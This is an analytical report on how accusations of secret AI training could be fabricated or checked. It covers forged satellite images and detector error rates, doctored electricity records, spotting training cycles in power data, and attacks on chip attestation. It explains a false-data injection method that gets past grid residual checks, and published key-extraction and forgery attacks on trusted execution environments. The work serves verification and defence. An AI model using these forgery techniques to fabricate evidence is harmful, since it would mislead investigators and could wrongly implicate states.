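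Epoch AI estimates that Horinger holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, but the images do not show the chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's cooling capacity from the type, number and size of the cooling units, converts that into power for the computers, and then into chips using information on which chips the owner probably has. A half-empty hall could look the same from above as a full one, and for some buildings Epoch AI also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole district.

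Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. A hostile analyst could make the same error on purpose, using a genuine image and a plausible calculation. Investigators should therefore ask to see the calculation as well as the image.

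### Small sites and the public catalog

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that satellites can dependably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a test by one researcher, Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Those four were all 3.2 megawatts or less, so the test provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

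Their physical explanation makes the limit more believable. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 100 H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Deliberate concealment could also hide larger sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

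Someone framing a state would have reason to allege a small site. If the accuser circles an ordinary-looking warehouse and says that it contains 2,000 chips, images from other satellites will show the same warehouse, which neither refutes nor supports the accusation. Investigators should say so plainly, and the accusation would have to rest on other evidence. An alleged site with 50,000 chips is easier to check, since its cooling plant should be visible unless someone has worked hard to hide it.

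Investigators could also look for the site in Epoch AI's public catalog of AI data centers. Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90 percent interval 30 to 79 percent). Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent of the world's chips is out of date. It matches the catalog's launch, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

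Even so, a site's absence from the catalog proves little, because the catalog probably omits around half of the world's capacity. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, so an American company accused of running a secret site could point to a longer public record than a Chinese or Gulf company could.

### Checking a suspect image

Investigators should first ask for the original file, not a screenshot. The satellite's operator can confirm whether the image is in its archive, and the file should record the satellite, time, coordinates and viewing angle. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so anyone can calculate whether the satellite was overhead at the recorded time. They can also calculate whether the sun would have cast the shadows in the picture. These checks would have exposed two wartime fakes. One had gibberish coordinates, according to Dawn. The other came from an X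 account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that DW says publishes only on Weibo and WeChat. An intelligence agency might refuse to hand over its original, since the file would reveal how good its satellites are.

The next step is to get another operator's image of the same place, since a forger who alters one company's picture doesn't change the images in a competitor's archive. When photographs of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger circulated, Vantor's own satellite images helped show they were fake. For a data center, an image from a few weeks before or after the alleged date is usually enough.

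Investigators can next check radar and thermal images, which record different physical properties. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses and measures the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, and it can show whether a large structure stands at the site. A working data center gives off heat, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started operating. Drones need permission to fly, so if the accused state refused access, investigators would have only coarser readings from satellites. The later discussion of the site's power covers how to calculate whether the heat fits the alleged training run.

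Investigators should then look at older images. Buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of construction to full operation, so a large data center should have a long visible history. Sentinel-2's images are free and frequent, and Epoch AI finds them good enough to detect land clearing and new buildings despite their low resolution. Older images would expose an invented building, but they are less useful if the accuser says the state put chips in an existing factory.

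Ground photographs come last, mainly because they are the hardest to get. They can show nameplates, cables and delivery trucks, but the accused state may control who can approach the site. Local building permits can help too. In the United States, data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the owner's name. Many other countries don't publish these documents.

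### How well software detects fakes

Software can examine an image within seconds, but it can be less accurate at detecting AI-made images from sources and AI models it wasn't trained on. In the most informative recent test, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026, *GDD*) trained five detectors on genuine overhead images and images made entirely by AI. Four of the five scored 94 to 99 percent on images from the same sources and models, but 69 to 82 percent on images from sources and models that were new to them.

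| Detector | Accuracy, familiar material | Accuracy, new material | Genuine images wrongly flagged, new material | AI-made images missed, new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 70% | 32% | 28% |
| AIDE | 99% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 79% | 21% | 22% |

If these error rates held in a real dispute, a flag from DINOv3-sup would multiply the odds that an image was AI-made by about ten (72 percent divided by 7 percent), while a flag from Co-SPY would less than double them. A clean result from DINOv3-sup would cut the odds to about a third, which is useful but far from proof that the image was real.

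The false-positive rate matters most when an accusation is true. Arndt and colleagues warn that genuine overhead images vary widely with the sensor and the processing, and that a detector tuned closely to the genuine images it trained on can mistake new ones for fakes. Such a detector might therefore flag a real photograph of a secret data center as AI-made if the photograph came from a national satellite whose images were not in the training data, and the accused state would have good reason to publish that result.

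These error rates apply only to images that AI made from scratch. The Tehran Times image was a real photograph with false damage added, and a data center forgery might similarly add cooling units to a real building. Arndt and colleagues measured how well software marks the altered part of a picture using F1, which reaches 1 only if the software marks every altered pixel and no others. A program called TruFor scored 0.80 on their images after training on the same kinds of edits. After training on an older collection, whose edits came from other AI tools, it scored 0.95 on that collection but only 0.27 on their images. When trained on their images and tested on the older collection, it scored 0.41.

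Older test sets may have made detection software look more accurate than it is. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports blur, warped features and even website logos in earlier sets of fakes. Its own set pairs 30 more careful edits with 30 genuine images and includes each image's collection data, the kind of supporting data an investigator would have. Sixty images are too few for reliable error rates.

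None of these experiments involved a forger who kept revising a picture until it got past the software. A well-resourced forger could do that, so the error rates would probably be higher in a dispute between states.

### Watermarks and signed records

A SynthID hit is stronger evidence than a detector's score because Google's tools add the mark deliberately. But it doesn't show which part of the image is false, and a genuine photograph that was only sharpened with one of those tools might also produce a hit. A miss is much weaker evidence, because other companies' tools may not add the mark and it doesn't always survive.

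On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users generate images of any place from a typed description. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reported that Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, had asked for images including a nuclear plant in Iran, and the tool had refused none of his requests. Google withdrew the feature a day later. It said every image carried an invisible watermark, but tests showed that users could get around it, and some outside detectors failed on the images, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca na splet poslala nevarne ponaredke*.

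A signed provenance record marks genuine images rather than detecting fakes. The satellite operator would attach a digital signature to each file, covering the image and the time and place it was taken. Anyone could then check that the file came from the operator and that nobody had altered it since. C2PA, an industry standard, already provides a format for such records. There appears to be no experiment on signed satellite images comparable to the detector tests, so how they would hold up in a dispute can only be inferred. A missing signature would not show that an image was fake as long as many operators don't sign their images and many websites strip the record out. Even with a valid signature, people would have to trust whoever held the signing key.

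Signatures also depend on the original supplier being honest about an image's source. Der Spiegel removed several pictures of the Iran war that were very likely AI-generated. The Decoder reports that they came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labeling them. If an agency had signed them on receipt, the signature would have recorded a false origin.

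### Genuine images with false captions

Software that looks for altered pixels can't detect an unaltered image with a false description. Summers found that a video of "CIA headquarters in Dubai" on fire showed a residential building burning in the nearby city of Sharjah in 2015. A picture of the Burj Khalifa tower supposedly on fire showed it in fog, also in 2015. Earlier publications of the video and the picture disproved both claims. The same kind of search could expose a satellite image of a data center labeled with the wrong place or date, as could a comparison with older images of the site.

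A false statement about what a data center is for is much harder to disprove. TechNode (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The sources said DeepSeek intended to use the chips to answer users' requests and had no current plans to train models on them. Elsewhere in the region, the operator VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as handling training-related work, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Satellite images of the two sites would not show which was meant for training. Both descriptions rely on people's statements, and either site could change its work without changing the building.

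Ownership can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI describes the Ulanqab chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. An accuser could drop the word "possibly", add a genuine image of the campus and blame ByteDance for a prohibited training run. Nobody could show that the accusation was false by examining the image, so investigators would have to check the lease, the operator's records and the work the chips had done.

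## Doctored electricity records and what the grid records independently

The companies that generate, carry and sell electricity all measure how much a data center uses, mostly for billing and to keep the grid stable. Someone who wants an ordinary site to look like it hosts a huge training run could inflate one of its electricity records, but the false figure would have to match readings held by companies with no stake in the dispute.

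Evidence on how well such a forgery would work comes from field measurements near data centers, laboratory measurements on single chips, simulations of whole facilities, and the theory that grid operators use to run their networks. The field measurements apply well to a real investigation, because an investigator would use the same instruments on the same kind of building. The error rates from laboratories and simulations apply less well, since none of them come from a real site with thousands of chips.

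### Who holds which record

A monthly electricity bill gives the total energy a customer used and often the customer's highest demand. Suppose an accuser publishes a bill showing that a site averaged 60 megawatts over a 30-day month when it averaged 40. The false 20 megawatts add up to 14,400 megawatt-hours. The utility's copy of the bill would differ, the customer's bank would have no record of a matching payment, and the substation that feeds the site would not have delivered the extra energy.

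Interval meters record the energy used in each quarter-hour, half-hour or hour. Those readings have to add up to the bill, and they rise and fall with the weather, maintenance and power cuts, so a forger has many more details to get right.

Control rooms monitor the whole grid, and their systems typically update every one to five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the US Department of Energy. The power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it, so an altered reading for one site won't fit the readings around it.

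Two other kinds of instrument are much faster. A phasor measurement unit measures the size, timing and frequency of the mains wave and reports them 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Engineers call these reports synchrophasors. A waveform recorder keeps the wave itself, sampled thousands of times a second. Waveform files are so large that most recorders save only short stretches when a disturbance triggers them, so there may be no waveform for the date an investigator is checking.

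| Record | Detail | Who usually holds it | What a false entry would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One total a month | Utility, customer | Payments, interval readings, substation deliveries |
| Interval-meter data | 15 to 60 minutes | Utility or metering company, customer | The bill, other meters on the same line |
| Control-room data | 1 to 5 seconds | Grid operator, and neighboring operators for shared lines | Flows at nearby substations, generators' own meters |
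| Synchrophasors and waveforms | 30 or more readings a second | Transmission companies, some research networks | Frequency elsewhere on the grid, other instruments nearby |

Only records with the most frequent readings can distinguish training from other work, because the pattern that identifies training repeats about once a second. A doctored bill could support a claim that a site used too much power, but no bill, genuine or doctored, could support a claim that the site was training a model instead of answering users' requests.

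### Dating a recording by its mains hum

Mains current alternates at a nominal 60 times a second in the United States and 50 in most of Europe and Asia. The actual frequency varies slightly all the time because generation never matches demand exactly, and it varies in the same way everywhere on a connected grid. *ANCHOR-Grid* (2025), a paper on authenticating grid data, shows simultaneous frequency traces from two American cities 180 miles apart and gives the usual range in the United States as 59.98 to 60.02 Hz.

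Forensic examiners use small changes in mains frequency to date recordings. A recorder running near mains wiring often picks up a faint hum. The examiner extracts the hum, tracks its frequency, and searches a database of past mains frequency for a matching stretch. A good match gives the date, the time and the grid. The continental United States has three separate grids, so it needs three reference databases. SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* (2014), from an American working group on digital evidence, noted that European examiners had already used the technique in some cases. SWGDE wanted blind tests of the method before examiners relied on it.

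In a dispute over prohibited training, frequency analysis would be most useful for checking a video that supposedly shows the inside of a secret data hall. A video with only a 60 Hz hum is unlikely to come from mainland China, where mains power runs at 50 Hz. If the hum matches the grid claimed in the caption but a different month, the caption's date is wrong. Copying the video can add a second hum from the grid where the copy was made, so the examiner has to separate the two.

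A match between a recording's hum and the grid's reference data is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because it can't show whether the recording was made in a data hall or in a building a thousand miles away on the same grid. SWGDE reports that researchers have located major disturbances to within about 100 miles by timing how they spread across the eastern US grid, but those researchers had clean data from dedicated instruments. Some recordings have no detectable hum. SWGDE also warns that someone could overlay a reference signal on a recording, and doubts that restricting access to the reference data would help, since anyone can record the mains from a wall socket.

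*ANCHOR-Grid* applied the same idea to grid data in a simulation. When one data packet in 500 was forged, the system caught 99.8 percent of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of genuine packets. At one in 50, it caught 97.5 percent and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent. These results depend on forgers being unable to predict the frequency from moment to moment. Someone doctoring last year's file could look up last year's frequency, so the check would catch only careless forgers of old records.

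A bill contains no frequency trace, and neither does a table of quarter-hour readings. Frequency analysis can't authenticate either of them.

### How little one site moves the frequency

An accuser might claim that the frequency record itself shows a secret data center switching on. A simple formula shows why that is implausible on a large grid:

frequency change = load change ÷ stiffness

A grid's stiffness is the number of megawatts it takes to move its frequency by a given amount. If a very large grid has a stiffness of 2,500 megawatts per 0.1 Hz, an assumed round figure, a site that suddenly drew 100 megawatts would lower the frequency by 4 millihertz. That is a fifth of the 20 millihertz by which American mains frequency ordinarily strays. If the real stiffness were half or double the assumed figure, the drop would be 8 or 2 millihertz, still too small to pick out from the effects of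 other customers switching equipment on and off. A small island grid is far less stiff, so a 100-megawatt step there could be obvious.

Very large changes in load do show up in the grid's frequency. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary transmission fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 that caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center load to disconnect at once. On the same assumption, a loss of that size would raise the frequency by 60 millihertz. Someone looking only at the frequency could tell that a lot of load had disconnected, but not that data centers were responsible.

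### Telling training from other work

In each step of a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less power while they exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite the published account of training Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, in which power use across the data center swung by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Power use during inference (running a finished model to answer requests) is usually less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times.

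For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and trained software to sort them into training, inference and other computing. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updated the model's weights.

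Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the same type of chip but fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This meant he didn't need examples of every way to disguise training. Both experiments need a probe on the chip's own cables, which a grid operator doesn't have.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on the whole building's supply would be enough to detect training. A training run's power draw has a rhythm, which drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. Their program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that best follows the strongest signal, with a penalty for every jump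 in frequency, and reports training if that path scores above a threshold. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs without drift, but only 59 percent when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 Hz. The path-following program caught all of them.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Control-room data is too slow, at one reading every one to five seconds.

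The table gives the main error rates, including those from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). That study used nine kinds of chip telemetry, which the operator's software could falsify.

| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | Permitted work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% of all traces sorted correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Included in the 97% |
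| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | All 188 scored bouts of training hidden among inference | 0.6% of windows generating text, 0.1% idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day | 1% of windows, by design |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip telemetry | 98% accuracy | 43% caught | Included in the 98% |

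At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off the detector about three times a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many windows, which produced only 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. Someone framing the site could publish just one of the falsely flagged windows. The trace would be genuine, so investigators should insist on seeing the whole day.

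Even a reliable detection from the building's supply wouldn't prove that training took place, because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, the program finds a regular cycle whatever its cause. Large batches of inference and some non-AI computing can produce similar cycles. The power-management circuit on a single Nvidia A100 produced a signal at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, inside the range they search. A site may also be allowed small training runs, which produce the same kind of cycle as forbidden ones.

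The tests also leave out loads that only imitate training, on the grounds that a cheater gains nothing by fabricating evidence against itself. A faction inside the accused state might have a reason to fake training, but it would need control of a large share of the site's chips, and the scheduling records would show who had booked them.

Kimpson's single-chip method can also falsely flag an honest operator. When he left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An accused operator should ask which kinds of work the inspectors recorded before they began monitoring.

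Power readings are an even poorer measure of how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the clock speed and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on A100 chips. They calculated the most hidden work that even a perfect power record could fail to rule out, as a fraction of everything the machine could do in its declared number format. The worst case was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41. Extra checks, such as repeating the declared work, brought the figure down to 0.059. An accuser who converts megawatts into chips or FLOP therefore has to justify a wide margin of error, and an innocent state can't clear itself with a power record alone.

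### What utilities have measured near data centers

In October 2024 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, noticed power swings from a large cryptocurrency-mining data center. Synchrophasors, reporting 30 times a second, showed swings of 25 megawatts at 7.5 Hz, while a waveform recorder at the same location showed swings of 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that 30 reports a second can't follow anything faster than 15 Hz, so the swings appeared at a false, lower frequency, and the synchrophasors' filtering roughly halved their size. Both records were genuine, but an investigator who didn't know how the instruments worked could have taken the disagreement for tampering.

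The same limitation could help expose a forgery. A supposed synchrophasor record showing a 23 Hz swing at full size would be suspicious, because the filter should have shrunk it.

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that synchrophasors measure swings between 0.1 and 2 Hz very well but can understate or misplace faster ones. The main cycle of a training run falls in the slower range, so many transmission companies already have instruments that can record it, if one is close to the site. Utilities have growing reasons to keep these records. American Transmission Company, for example, has proposed that large customers' repetitive swings stay below 25 megawatts, and ERCOT has proposed a limit of 10 megawatts within any five seconds.

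Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, has published two cases that show how easily a data center's electrical behavior can be misread. In *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (2025), Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues describe a two-hour episode that began shortly after four hydroelectric units shut down. Staff at several substations noticed flickering, and synchrophasor measurements showed the voltage swinging about 14.7 times a second.

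The stored data had only 30 readings a second, so a 15.3 Hz oscillation would have looked the same as a 14.7 Hz one. A waveform recorder happened to have saved six minutes from the start of the episode, and its data confirmed 14.7 Hz. The engineers then traced the swings to the data centers by comparing power flows at surrounding substations. The sites' owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of the uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running when the mains fails.

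An accuser could have presented the same record as evidence of a secret machine. The utility could locate the source from its own measurements, but it needed the owner to identify the equipment responsible. An accused state that kept everyone out of the building would lose its best chance to give an innocent explanation.

In July 2025 Dominion saw power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line just after another line went out of service, which looked like grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues checked longer records and found the same 0.4 Hz swings before the outage. The swings came from the normal cycle of one 100-megawatt data center, and the outage had only shifted its power onto a single line.

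The swings spread out so much across the wider grid that they did not show up at the nearest power plant. Anyone who presents a clean trace of one site's swings must therefore have had an instrument near the site, and investigators can ask who owned the instrument and request the original data.

The data center's main cycle also changed, from 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 to 0.2 Hz for much of the time afterwards, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared almost a year after the site started up. The engineers didn't establish what work the computers were doing at each stage. A new cycle is therefore poor evidence that a secret training run has begun, even though 0.4 Hz falls in the range where Kimpson and colleagues look for training.

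Investigators can sometimes check whether an electricity record comes from the place on its label, because synchrophasor readings carry small local traits. Cui, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Characterization of Synchrophasor Data Against Spoofing Attacks in Smart Grids*, used these traits to detect records whose source labels an attacker had altered, and tested the method on real measurements. It could help when an accuser presents a genuine record from one data center as coming from another.

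### Finding the altered reading

The method that grid control rooms use to detect faulty meters also catches crude forgeries. Software calculates the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, which engineers call state estimation. The difference between a reading and the value the best fit predicts is called the residual, and large residuals mean that something is wrong.

Suppose two lines with negligible losses feed a data center, one carrying 60 megawatts and the other 40, and a forger changes the site's meter reading from 100 to 150. If each line has only one meter, the site load that best fits all three readings is about 133 megawatts, and each reading differs from that fit by about 17. The grid operator can tell that at least one reading is wrong, but not which.

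With a meter at both ends of each line, the best fit gives 125 megawatts for the site. Each of the four line readings differs from the fit by 12.5 megawatts and the site's reading differs by 25, so the extra meters make the altered reading stand out.

In 2009 the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how a forger could get past this check. Write all the readings as a list z. The layout of the grid is a table of numbers, H, which converts the grid's condition x into the readings that the meters ought to give. Apart from small errors, z = Hx. The software finds the best-fitting condition, x̂, and calculates the residuals:

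z − Hx̂

Suppose the forger invents a change in the grid's condition, c, and alters every reading by exactly the amount that c would cause, which is Hc. The best fit moves to x̂ + c, and the residuals become:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings leave the residuals unchanged, so the software raises no alarm. The proof uses a simplified, linear model of power flows, and Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the attack on standard model grids, not on a working network. The conclusion still holds for the usual residual check, which can catch readings that contradict one another but not a complete set of false readings that agree.

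### Many meters, several owners

Making the records agree takes a lot of work. In the example, the forger would have to raise the site's meter reading to 150 megawatts and also raise the readings at both ends of both lines. To account for the extra 50 megawatts, the forger would then have to raise the readings at the next substations, and so on until reaching a generator that supposedly produced more or another customer that supposedly used less. Generators and customers keep their own meters because they are paid or charged based on the readings, so they would have grounds to object. A single missed meter could expose the forgery.

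Liu, Ning and Reiter considered an attacker who deceives a control room in real time. A person framing a state may only want convincing false records of a past period, which are easier to produce because nobody is using them to run the grid. But the companies that took the original readings still have them in their archives. The forger must also change those archives, including any backups, or hope that nobody compares them with the false records. Investigators should therefore get the readings directly from each company, even when the accuser offers a complete set.

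How much protection this gives depends on who owns the grid. In much of the United States, separate companies may own the power plant, the transmission lines and the local network, and a forger would need access to all of them. In most of China, one state-owned company runs both the transmission lines and the local network, so an outsider would have fewer companies to break into, although breaking into that one may be very hard. The bigger problem is that an innocent Chinese government would struggle to defend itself, because the residual check couldn't rule out that the state had produced a consistent set of false readings. Meter readings from lines that cross a border would help a little, since a foreign operator holds a copy, but they reveal almost nothing about one building far inside the country.

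An accuser could also avoid the grid's records by claiming that the secret site generates its own electricity. Some large data centers run on their own gas turbines, and a utility's meters don't record the output of a plant that isn't connected to the grid. The investigator would have to look for the plant's fuel supply instead.

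## Forged chip telemetry and hardware attestation

Electricity meters can't show what any particular chip was doing, so an accuser might present logs from the chips themselves, in which thousands of accelerators run at full load for weeks in a hall that the accused state says was idle. Such a log may be plain telemetry, which is text that anyone can write, or it may come with hardware attestation, which includes a signature that only one particular chip should be able to make.

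Most of the evidence that a valid signature can accompany a false statement comes from laboratory attacks, in which researchers defeat a product's security on equipment they control. A single successful attack proves that this is possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone has exploited the weakness.

### Plain telemetry

Software on an AI server regularly logs each chip's power draw, temperature, clock speed and load. Nothing in an unsigned log ties these figures to a particular chip. Someone with access to the monitoring system can edit the log, and an outsider can write a complete one without owning any AI chips.

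The figures in a forged log have to be consistent with one another. A chip's temperature follows its power draw with a short lag, and chips in warmer air run hotter at the same load. In a hall with thousands of chips, some will fail during a long run and disappear from the log until a technician replaces them. A forged log may lack these patterns or repeat the same random variation for many chips.

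A forger with access to a real cluster could avoid such mistakes by relabeling a genuine log. Investigators would then have to compare it with the accused site's job schedules, repair tickets and backups. These checks are based on how the hardware behaves, and there seems to be no published test of how well they would catch a forged log.

Unsigned logs are no better as a defense for an innocent state. In principle, attestation solves the problem for both sides.

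### How a chip signs a statement

Chip makers offer attestation mainly to customers who rent computers they don't control. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with trusted execution environments, protected areas intended to keep programs and data safe even from someone who controls the rest of the machine's software, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains. Attestation lets a remote customer check that these protections are in place.

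Hardware attestation begins in the factory, where the maker gives each chip a secret from which the chip derives a signing key. The maker also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. To verify a chip and its software, a customer sends it a challenge, which is a new random number. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, combines it with the challenge and signs the result. The customer checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's master key, and the fingerprint against the software they expected. Because the reply includes the new challenge, it can't be a recording of an older reply.

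On an AI server, the customer checks two reports together, one from the main processor and one from the Nvidia chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the Nvidia chip releases the keys for a protected session only after that check succeeds. The guarantee for an AI chip therefore depends partly on a processor from another company.

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software loaded at the start, but not the amount of computation, the model or the building. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that attestation "proves what code is running but not where". Baker and colleagues propose adding signed certificates that tie a finished model to the code and data that produced it. A forged certificate of this kind would be much more damaging than a forged ordinary report. Records of what was computed also raise problems separate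 from the signature.

The table lists who could make a false statement in the accused state's name at each link.

| Link | Who could abuse it | What might expose the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | The chip maker, or someone who copies secrets at the factory | Independent records of where the chip was |
| Maker's certificate | The maker, its host government, or a thief of the maker's master key | No matching entry in the maker's issuing records |
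| Fresh challenge | An accuser who controls a chip, invents a challenge and lies about when they sent it | A neutral body's record of the challenges it issued |
| Signed reply | A thief of the chip's key, or whoever holds the chip | A reply from the same chip in another place at the same time |
| Final check | A verifier who misreports the result | The original signed report, which others can check again |

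### Genuine signatures in the wrong hands

The chip maker's employees are best placed to forge an attestation. Sakurai notes that the maker of a processor knows either its signing key or the secret behind the key. In principle, the maker could sign a report in the name of any processor it had sold, and the report would pass every cryptographic check. A company that did this knowingly would risk its business, but its government might order it to cooperate, or a foreign intelligence service might copy the secrets. Investigators would have to look for evidence outside the report that contradicts it, such as proof that the chip was elsewhere.

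Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is a well-known precedent for the use of stolen signing keys. It came to light in 2010. Some of its files carried valid digital signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as legitimate drivers. Neither company is thought to have taken part in the attack. Someone had obtained their private signing keys, and the public still doesn't know how. VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it in July 2010, and within days researchers found a driver with JMicron's signature.

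Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. If the attribution is right, at least one government has already signed software with the keys of uninvolved companies. But the purpose of those signatures was to get the software onto computers, and few people blamed Realtek, one of the companies, which had no obvious reason to attack Iran. A state accused of secret AI training would have an obvious motive, so observers would be more likely to believe a signature that seemed to come from its chips.

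Someone with access to a chip may not need to steal anything to fabricate evidence. For example, a foreign customer could rent servers in the accused state, load suspicious software and collect genuine attestation reports. The cloud company's account and payment records would then be more informative than the signatures about who ran the software.

### What TEE.fail broke

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections sold by all three companies, though the results differed by company.

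The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX machines that had Intel's top trust rating, "UpToDate". They could then sign any report without running any protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at that rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected area of AMD's newest server processors. This was a serious leak, but they did not forge AMD's own attestation.

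Nvidia's chips were vulnerable in a different way, which did not require extracting a key from the chip. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran programs without protection while still passing the check.

The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could have carried out the attack, though defenders of these products had argued that such attacks required a well-funded laboratory.

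Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. The advisory covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change the part of the processor responsible. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, and the Ethereum forum post adds that AMD planned no firmware updates.

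The companies' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who trusts the operator to guard the building. Under an AI agreement, however, the other states distrust the operator, and even an innocent operator might have a disloyal technician.

### What a valid signature still proves

After TEE.fail, a valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not which machine produced the report or where that machine was. The signature still narrows the possibilities, because the maker's certificate ties each key to one chip's identity. If an accuser extracts the key from a server in its own laboratory, the forged reports will carry that server's identity, so the accuser must also persuade people that the server belongs to the accused state.

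A forger would struggle to attribute a server to the accused state if a registry already listed it in another country. This would be much easier if the server had been smuggled and nobody could say who owned it. To sign in the name of a server that the accused state has declared, the forger would need access to that server, perhaps before delivery or during a repair. Sakurai suggests that owners can reset some machines' attestation data when they install them. An owner who did this and kept a record could argue that a key stolen during shipping was no longer in use.

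Investigators given an Nvidia attestation report should ask for the main processor's report from the same session and check that the two belong together. Even a matching pair is inconclusive because of TEE.fail, so they would also want the registered location of both chips on the date in question.

### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Two attacks published in 2026 used only software and needed no physical access to the hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in *Fabricked* that a malicious cloud operator could forge AMD attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

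Possible forgers therefore include people who control a server remotely, such as a cloud company's administrators and perhaps hackers who gain the same control. Firmware updates can help against software attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a security bulletin from August, lists updates for one flaw in its security firmware. But an update doesn't help if someone has already copied a chip's root secret and the chip still uses it.

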